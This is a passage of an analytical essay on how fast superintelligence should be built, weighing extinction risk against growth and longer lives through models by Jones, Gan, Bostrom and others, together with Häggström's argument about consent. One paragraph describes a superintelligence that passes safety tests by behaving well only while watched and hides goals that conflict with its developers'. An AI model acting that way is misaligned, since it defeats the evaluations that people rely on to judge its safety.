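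Averages also hide a disagreement between richer and poorer people about how much risk to accept. With a *γ* of 2, the formula implies that a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8%. Both would die in the same catastrophe, and they disagree only because the poorer person has more use for money. The poorer person's willingness to accept the risk also depends on receiving a full share of the growth.

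### Adding longer lives

An AI that could multiply growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposed that it might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk that would then be acceptable:

| *γ* | 10% growth only | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth only | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
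|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years, unlike extra purchases, keep their value as people get richer, and they offset the risk directly because both are measured in time alive. Jones used an effective discount rate of 1% a year. Adding a 1% death rate reduces the weight of future years by 2% a year, so they total 1/0.02, or 50, per living person. With a 0.5% death rate, they total 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about as much as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify an extinction risk of up to about 25%. Growth adds only a little more when *γ* is 2 or 3.

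Most forecasters expect life expectancy to fall far short of doubling this century. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast that it would be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. By the same arithmetic, those ten years would be worth a risk of about 6%, even if everyone received them at once. That is less than the 8-percentage-point gap between the panel's forecasts of catastrophe in the two scenarios, although not all of those catastrophes would kill everyone.

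Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk further. When Jones lowered the discount rate far enough, the acceptable risk for an AI that brought both infinite wealth and longer lives rose above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never, so this result is compatible with the argument that a long future makes safety more important than speed. If a safer AI could bring the same longer lives 20 years later, distant generations would lose nothing by the delay. The delay would hurt the people who die during those 20 years, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes their life expectancy the basis for deciding when to build.

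### Pausing to make AI safer

Houlden made two changes to the simpler model. In the first, consumption grows by 2% a year even when AI is off, and the risk arrives gradually. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and a *γ* of almost 1, this reduces the time that AI should run from 37 years to 15. The time is shorter because AI adds only 8 percentage points to growth, and because extinction would also destroy the prosperity that people could have reached without AI.

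The second change lets the planner pause before using AI, so that safety research can reduce the risk. Houlden assumed that AI would bring 30% growth, and that a six-month pause would cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. It raised the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, but did slight harm in most other cases because it delayed the growth.

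A pause is worth less to a planner who gains little from extra consumption, because such a planner would run AI for only a few years, leaving less total risk for the pause to reduce. This result depends on being able to switch AI off and keep the wealth it has created. If nobody can switch off a superintelligence, even a brief use of it may carry the full risk, and making it safer beforehand is worth much more.

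Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if each year of waiting reduced the risk by 10% or 20%. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would lower a 1% yearly risk to about 0.6% and 0.27%, but no pause in many other cases. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones, but not always the best overall. The corrected results include pauses in more cases. The post still contains the old table, which is not reliable evidence that pausing is a mistake.

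### Paying to reduce the risk

If AI is coming anyway, governments can still spend money to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) again starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending more than 5% of national income annually, if the money removed the whole risk. The calculation gives no value to future generations.

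Jones then allowed for spending that only partly works. His main case assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In his March 2025 version, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%. The best choice was to spend at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and nothing in a third, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

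The main result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million it starts from. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The formula appears to compare the benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. If we count all ten years, even the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. With a 5% risk and the same assumptions about effectiveness, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth.

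A smaller program is much easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. That is a third of 1% of national income, or about $300 per American. At $10 million per life, a year's spending is worth the money if it reduces everyone's risk of death by 1 in 33,000. Early spending on a neglected problem could plausibly achieve that reduction, even if spending a whole year's national income would achieve little per dollar.

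Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for a program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. Their program would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they think it would reduce the probability of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

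A reduction of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. They also assume that the government pays the full cost up front and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, including $517 billion for Americans already alive. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

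These totals leave out almost everyone the program would save. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a disaster that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives on average, and fewer than 4% of them are American. So a single government has too little reason to pay for protection that benefits the whole world. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of programs too expensive for any one of them.

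The weakest part of the case is the claimed 0.1-point reduction, which is the authors' judgement. Most of the budget is for pandemics, while AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. By the authors' cautious method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction to expect from $10 billion, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

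### A ceiling and a deadline

The effectiveness of safety research is also the main unknown in a model of how to pace AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. The delay is limited because a rival could overtake a developer that waits longer. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

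In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger systems and researching safety. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes these figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

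Without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

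Gan proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. This policy needs safety research to be at most 21% more productive than the minimum that any policy would need. At that productivity, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central assumption, customers lose only 4.1% under a version with seven and a half months of initial research.

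Gan does not convert lost services into risk, but the value of a statistical life allows a rough comparison. Suppose a loss of control would kill everyone, and the policy reduced its probability by only 0.67 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction in the model. That reduction would be worth about $67,000 to each American. If AI services were worth as much as today's entire US economy, losing 13% of them for five years would cost each American about $55,000. The policy could therefore be worthwhile even if the 75% estimate is far too pessimistic, provided that safety research works at all.

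A delay reduces risk only if researchers use the time to make systems safer. Gan separates the danger of operating an advanced system, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance however slowly it happens. Without safety work, slower development adds months of the first danger and does not reduce the second. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a related model in which a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are inputs to the model, so they are not evidence that a real pause would work that well.

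The ceiling isn't very strict. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling is 1% a month for each company, and a single company at that level for a year would run an 11% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe meant extinction, that risk would be more than twice the risk Jones's planner would accept for 10% growth alone when *γ* is 2.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who knows less than the company it regulates. People can learn about a technology's dangers by expanding its use or by waiting, but expansion may be irreversible. A company that captures much of the benefit, or bears little of the harm, will tend to expand too quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Among rules with that guarantee, this is the only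 one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The company remains free to go slower if it discovers a danger the regulator has missed.

The proof concerns the form of the rule, but setting the limit requires putting numbers on how good success would be and how bad failure would be. Two regulators could both adopt an adaptive speed limit but set very different speeds if one counts only living people and the other counts every possible future life.

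### What the price leaves out

Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think it is worse. If losing everyone were only twice as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, a 1% yearly risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption instead of 6%. The planner would then refuse an AI that brought 10% growth, whatever the value of *γ*.

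The market evidence behind the $10 million also concerns a different kind of risk. A worker on a high roof usually accepts the risk in return for higher pay. Extinction risk from AI is involuntary for nearly everyone, and people can't avoid it by changing jobs. EPA notes that people value safety differently depending on whether a risk is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic, but that researchers disagree on how much to adjust for this, and even in which direction.

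Measuring benefits by what people will pay can also give the rich more influence, because they can pay more for the same protection. The EPA avoids this within the United States by using one value for everyone, regardless of income. That is a moral decision to treat lives equally. A calculation for the whole world would have to do the same or count a death in Malawi for less than a death in Switzerland.

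The method also assumes that compensation is possible in principle, which is a problem when the risk is extinction. A government can tax the people who benefit from a new road or factory and help those who are worse off. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A government could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but some would refuse any payment, and a shared risk cannot be imposed only on those who accept.

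## How fast should AI be built if only living people count?

People who refuse a risk of extinction will still die of other causes. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could end ageing, people it might have saved would die during each year of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, circulated in February 2026, Bostrom asks when to launch it if we care only about people alive today. This departs sharply from his 2003 argument that safety matters far more than speed on the total view. He now compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

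### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

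If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. At exactly 97%, each person would have an average of 42 years left, but that average combines a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years with a 97% chance of dying immediately.

The threshold depends on how many years a successful launch would add. If it adds *G* years, the highest acceptable risk is *G*/(40 + *G*):

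| Years added by success | Highest risk that does not lower life expectancy |
|---|---|
| One week | 1 in 2,090 |
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

The first row is the running example. Bostrom includes the 20-year gain in case ageing proves untreatable. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the last two thresholds would rise to 67% and 98.6%.

### When to launch

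Bostrom's main question is how long to wait if safety research is making the launch less dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that it falls at a rate *λ*. Let *m*₀ be each person's yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one. A successful launch then gives each person 1/*m*₁ more years on average. Waiting one more year has three effects on someone's life expectancy:

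- They gain a year of ordinary life.
- They gain *λp*/*m*₁ years because the launch becomes safer.
- They lose *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years because they may die before a launch that would have succeeded.

The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives *m*₁ + *λp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so people should wait until the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *λ*)

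With Bostrom's figures, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 20% a year, *λ* is 0.223 and the threshold is 9.8%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 7.3 years to fall to that threshold. (Approximating *λ* as 0.2 gives 7.7 years.) Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 7.3 years raises the average to about 1,060.

The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states the same rule as a waiting time, where *p*₀ is the risk today:

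*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *λ*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The formula reproduces Bostrom's published waiting times with one exception. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but his table has 14.3, which is the correct entry for an 80% risk. The table below corrects this entry and adds a row for a 20% fall.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
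|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if research is very fast, and waiting achieves little while people die if it is very slow. But if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting as long as ten years.

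The 1,400 years matter less than one might expect. If success gave people a million years, the wait in the 50% example would shrink only from 7.3 years to 7.2. If it added just 20 years, the wait would grow to about 12. Once the gain in lifespan is large, the best date depends mainly on each person's chance of living long enough to benefit.

### How many people die while waiting?

The result therefore depends heavily on *m*₀, and Bostrom's figure is too high for a short delay. If 2.5% of 8 billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual 62 million. He gets 2.5% by assuming that someone with 40 years left faces the same risk of death every year. But most people die old, so someone with 40 years left has a much lower risk than that over the next few years.

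The formula still works if we use the actual death rate. That rate is now about 0.8% a year, and it might reach 0.9% over the next decade as the people now alive grow older. With this rate, the risk at which we should launch falls from 9.8% to about 3.6%, and the wait if the risk starts at 50% grows from 7.3 years to about 12. Someone who puts today's risk at 5% should wait about two years instead of launching at once.

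Much of Bostrom's conclusion still holds after this correction. Twelve years is still short compared with the delays the total view can justify, and a person who counts only the living still has no reason to wait for near-certainty. But they should accept only about a third as much risk as his model implies.

### Impatience and better lives

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. The table shows their effects when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it:

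| Assumption added | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years favors caution because most of the centuries that people might gain are far away, while the death they risk would come soon. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years now, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. Objections to valuing people less because they live later have less force here, since people would be discounting their own later years.

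The more AI would improve people's lives, the stronger the case for launching it soon, because waiting postpones the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, even discounting the future favors speed, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 20% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above about 20%. If the risk started at 50%, people should wait about four years, because waiting would improve their chance of getting that life.

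The last row reflects the idea that a person's tenth century of life may be worth less than their first. Bostrom values *x* discounted years at *x* to the power of 0.74, so twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would reject a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as he thinks most people would. But the exponent comes from health economists' studies of how people value ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to lives of a thousand years.

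### Priority for the old and the sick

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to wait about four and a half years. A terminally ill person with an even chance of surviving the year should want to launch immediately. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they gain little from an early launch. If their yearly risk reaches 0.2% at 40, they should want to wait about 20 years.

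Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as prioritarians do, favors an earlier launch, because the sick and the old may not live to see a later one, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This argument depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom prefers to judge this by the whole length of each person's life, which in rich countries generally favors the old, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Judging by years lived so far would instead favor the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects that measure with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the younger patient has no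 stronger claim to it.

The case for speed faces a greater threat from the view that about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young would lose the most if it failed. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait. But he suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

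Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian who judges ex post would also consider how people fare if the launch goes wrong. A five-year-old who dies in that catastrophe has had a far worse life than an 80-year-old who dies of heart disease while waiting for a cure, so giving priority to the worst off becomes a reason for caution. The case for speed also requires the new treatments to reach poor people, and forecasters expect the gains from AI to be uneven.

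### Fast development, then a pause

The basic model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest just after the system exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Later progress will be slower because they will have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, a risk of 50% would fall as follows:

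| Time after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 20% |

After that, the risk falls by 2% a year. With all his other complications included, the best pause is 1.3 years, which nearly halves the risk. Pausing for five more years would lower the risk by only about six percentage points. If the risk started at 5%, the best pause would be under four months, and at 1% it would be best not to pause.

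If research speeds up once the system exists, developers have a reason to build it sooner and then pause before deploying it, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose they would normally need ten years to build it, during which the risk would fall by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best choice would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

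Skipping those ten years raises the risk at launch from 16% to 26%. In Bostrom's model, the extra risk is worth taking because 22% of the people now alive would die during the ten years. At the actual death rate, about 8% would. The fast route would then kill or fail to save about 2.1 billion of the people now alive, on average, and the slow route about 1.8 billion. If we keep Bostrom's assumptions about discounting, better lives and the value of extra years, the two routes are almost equally good. The case for a short pause is therefore stronger than the case for rushing to the point where the pause would begin.

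Rushing is also a mistake if the pause never happens, because in this scenario a developer who builds the system quickly and deploys it at once takes a 50% risk. Bostrom would prefer the leading company to pause by using up its lead on safety work, since the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he notes that the leader is at most a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need cooperation between rivals or government action.

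He lists many ways such action could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs, and a ban in some countries could move it to less careful ones. If computers kept improving during a pause, progress afterward might be dangerously sudden. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but most apply to the late pause he recommends as well as to an early one.

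In Bostrom's final model, researchers can test the system, then launch sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. They begin with no idea which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is the true risk, so their average estimate is 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If safety doesn't improve between tests, a single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

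A dangerous system might pass a safety test by behaving well only while researchers are watching. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours would probably hide the conflict from its developers. If harmful and harmless systems both pass, passing is no evidence of safety.

### The deal that kills 97%

In a footnote, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows us to read the risk as the expected share of the population that would die. A policy certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find the first policy monstrous, because it would kill 7.76 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries.

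The gamble may be even worse, for the reason Parfit gave in comparing his two wars, because it will probably leave no survivors. If the first policy is unacceptable, anyone who cares at all about future generations should reject the gamble too. The objection also applies to smaller risks. In the basic model, a launch with a 9.8% risk is as good as one that is certain to kill 9.8% of people and succeed for the rest.

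Bostrom has replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and the later models account for other considerations. He adds that selecting people to be killed may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The certain policy would also divide people into those who live for centuries and those who die at once, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

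These replies explain how someone could accept the gamble and reject the killing. But they rely on fairness between people and on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, neither of which is in the models. Someone who thinks these matter needs to include them before using the results to choose a launch date.

The models also treat immediate death as the worst possible outcome. A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a life in servitude lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as a successful future is good, each percentage point of the chance of servitude would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success. This could greatly lower the acceptable risk of extinction, though nobody has a good estimate of how likely servitude is.

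### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom compares people today to a patient with a fatal disease that only one operation can cure. But if ordinary medicine could slow ageing, it would make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year. If medicine cut the yearly death rate Bostrom assumes from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best wait would grow from 7.3 years to almost 19.

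Bostrom makes a similar point himself. He thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that new treatments would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. He also models a case in which death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as a system capable of superintelligence exists. In that case, with a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause in the scenario described above grows from 1.3 years to about 15.

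Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely longevity treatments are, although they would change his conclusion more than most of the things he models in detail. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late, when such AI is most capable.

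He gave a similar answer about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them. For a person who is frozen successfully, a delay of a few decades might do no harm.

Another problem is that Bostrom's model lowers everyone's risk of death on the day of the launch. But he says elsewhere that treatments discovered by AI just short of superintelligence would need clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might work faster, but it would still have to make the treatments and get them to billions of people.

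If every cure arrived ten years after the launch, the best launch date for the average person would hardly change, because delaying the launch would still delay the cures by the same amount. But the sickest people would lose most of the benefit. A patient with an even chance of surviving each year has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving ten. Slower cures therefore weaken the argument for hurrying for the sake of people who are already dying.

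The cures may also achieve less than Bostrom assumes. Even with rapid AI progress, the expert panel's forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is far below 1,400 years. That forecast does not assume superintelligence, and a system far more capable than any human scientist might extend life much further. But if success added only 20 years and we used the actual death rate, the formula would not favor launching yet at any risk above zero. Most people are already less likely to die in the next few years than they would be after such a launch, so they could wait until they were older.

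### What living people want

Living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. In his view, the paper's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

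Bostrom answered that concern for children favors a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He responded to the concern about understanding the world by pointing out that most people already don't know how their devices work, and that AI could explain things to them. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive matters, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of minimizing extinction risk, which he had set aside.

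That wish could change the launch date considerably. In the basic model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, waiting 12 years instead of 7.3 lowers average life expectancy by less than 5%, from about 1,060 years to 1,010, and cuts the risk of extinction from 9.8% to 3.4%. Anyone who would give up a twentieth of a very long life for that reduction in risk should prefer the longer wait, even if they don't value future people for their own sake.

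An earlier model by Binder (2021), which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites, shows what happens if humanity's survival is all that matters. The danger of waiting is then that something else will destroy humanity before superintelligence can protect it. If the yearly risk of this is *δ*, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches when

*p* = *δ*/(*δ* + *λ*)

This formula replaces each person's risk of death in Bostrom's formula with humanity's risk of extinction, and assumes no risk after a successful launch. If *δ* is 0.1% and the launch risk falls by 20% a year, the threshold is about 0.4%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 21 years to reach it. When the launch risk is between 9.8% and 0.4%, launching would increase the life expectancy of people in Bostrom's model but reduce humanity's chance of survival. If safety research lowered the risk from 20% to 5%, self-interested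 people could therefore decide to launch too early for humanity's good.

Häggström doubts that the model matches even people's views about their own lives. He expects that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would reject the question as absurd. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that such people are confused about their real interests when everyone's life is at stake. He also criticizes Bostrom for leaving out consent.

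Another critic points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. If a medieval king had been offered a 10% chance of 1,400 more years for everyone alive and a 90% chance that everyone would die, accepting would have raised life expectancy, but it would probably have prevented everyone now alive from existing. On a strict person-affecting view, the king would have had no reason to care about that. Anyone who finds this conclusion hard to accept has a reason to doubt the view itself, regardless of Bostrom's numbers.

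Bostrom says the person-affecting stance may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, but he does not argue that it is correct. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds this too convenient, because Bostrom chose to publish the case for speed first and leave the case for future generations until later, when it may be too late to matter. The criticism is fair as a concern about how policymakers may use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

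Some of Bostrom's supporters go further than he does. One argued in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. He pointed to falling birth rates, how little societies spend on preventing extinction, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest terms did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. This is some evidence that the public does not accept the total view. But people who want few children may still want a next generation, and people can neglect a danger because they think it unlikely or can do little about it.

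Supporters also argue that a government that blocks AI development would be responsible for the deaths of patients whom AI could have cured, much as someone who forcibly stopped a surgeon would be responsible for the patient's death. But an operation endangers only the patient, whereas a launch endangers everyone. One supporter who makes this argument admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Under the formula, a risk of 1% justifies speed even with the actual death rate, unless safety research would cut the risk by more than half each year. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by 20% a year, the best delay is about five years.

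## Who may expose everyone to such a risk?

A surgeon who is sure that an operation would improve a patient's prospects still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, calculations with expected values, discount rates and launch dates can show that a gamble is good for the people it endangers without establishing that someone else may take it for them.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his 2025 paper on AI with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has even more reason not to release a dangerous new model, because a release could kill 8 billion people instead of four and nobody can estimate the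 risk reliably. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has not asked the people a release would put at risk.

Häggström accepts that a new model may do far more good than saving five minutes. That difference matters because jumping to save five minutes is a bad bet whether or not the driver needs permission. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose about five months in expectation. To test whether permission matters in its own right, we need a good bet. Suppose a clinic across the canal can add ten years to each passenger's life but closes in five minutes. Jumping would now gain each of them about nine and a half years in expectation. The driver should still ask, and stop if any passenger says no, because a good bet justifies proposing the jump but doesn't give him the right to make it without their consent.

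Nobody outside the Manhattan Project gave permission for the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, though physicists had not ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Häggström finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model even though the report said only that it was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

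The two cases differ in ways that affect how much blame each group deserves. The physicists were working in secret during a war and could hardly have held a public debate, whereas AI companies can. But the physicists' question was about fixed laws of nature, and better calculations could settle it. An AI company can't establish before release how a new model will behave everywhere people use it.

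### A veto for everyone

In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand the risks and may refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern projects that affect everyone, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person may refuse, one refusal stops the project. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all 8 billion would agree would be about 1 in 3,000. Such a rule would have prevented most of the technology that made people rich. But Hansson argues that any weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

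Giving everyone a veto would not clearly favor caution either. A worried parent could veto launching AI, but delaying it affects everyone too, so a dying patient could veto that.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understand it. He thinks we have neither. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says at least "a solid majority of the world's population" would have to consent.

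A worldwide vote would protect each person much less than the right to refuse treatment protects a patient. If two-thirds of humanity voted for a launch, the other 2.7 billion people would face the danger against their will, and children and future generations would have no vote. No institution could currently hold such a vote. Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losers can try again at the next election, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for an irreversible gamble, though nobody has a principled way to decide how much more.

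Defenders of rapid AI development reply that no one consented to the status quo. Bostrom has written that we could equally say, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill us all. But consent limits what people may do to each other. No one inflicts ageing on us, so a company doesn't need our permission to leave it uncured. A government that bans AI, however, stops patients from getting a treatment that they might gladly risk their lives for, so it owes them a justification, just as a developer owes one to the people it endangers.

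### Risking lives and failing to save them

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this with two rescues. In one, the rescuers drive off to save five people from drowning and leave one person to die elsewhere. In the other, the rescuers can reach the five only by running over a man trapped on the road. Either way five people live and one dies, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible.

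This distinction applies fairly clearly to an AI company. If its system kills everyone, the company has caused those deaths, even if it meant no harm. If it decides not to build the system, people will die of diseases that the company did not cause.

Those who would delay AI are harder to classify. A person who decides not to develop it fails to help, but a government that bans it stops others from helping. The ban could be like holding back a lifeguard, or like protecting a crowd by stopping a lifeguard who is about to drive through it to reach the water. Which comparison fits better depends on how dangerous launching AI would be, so we can't classify a ban without estimating that risk.

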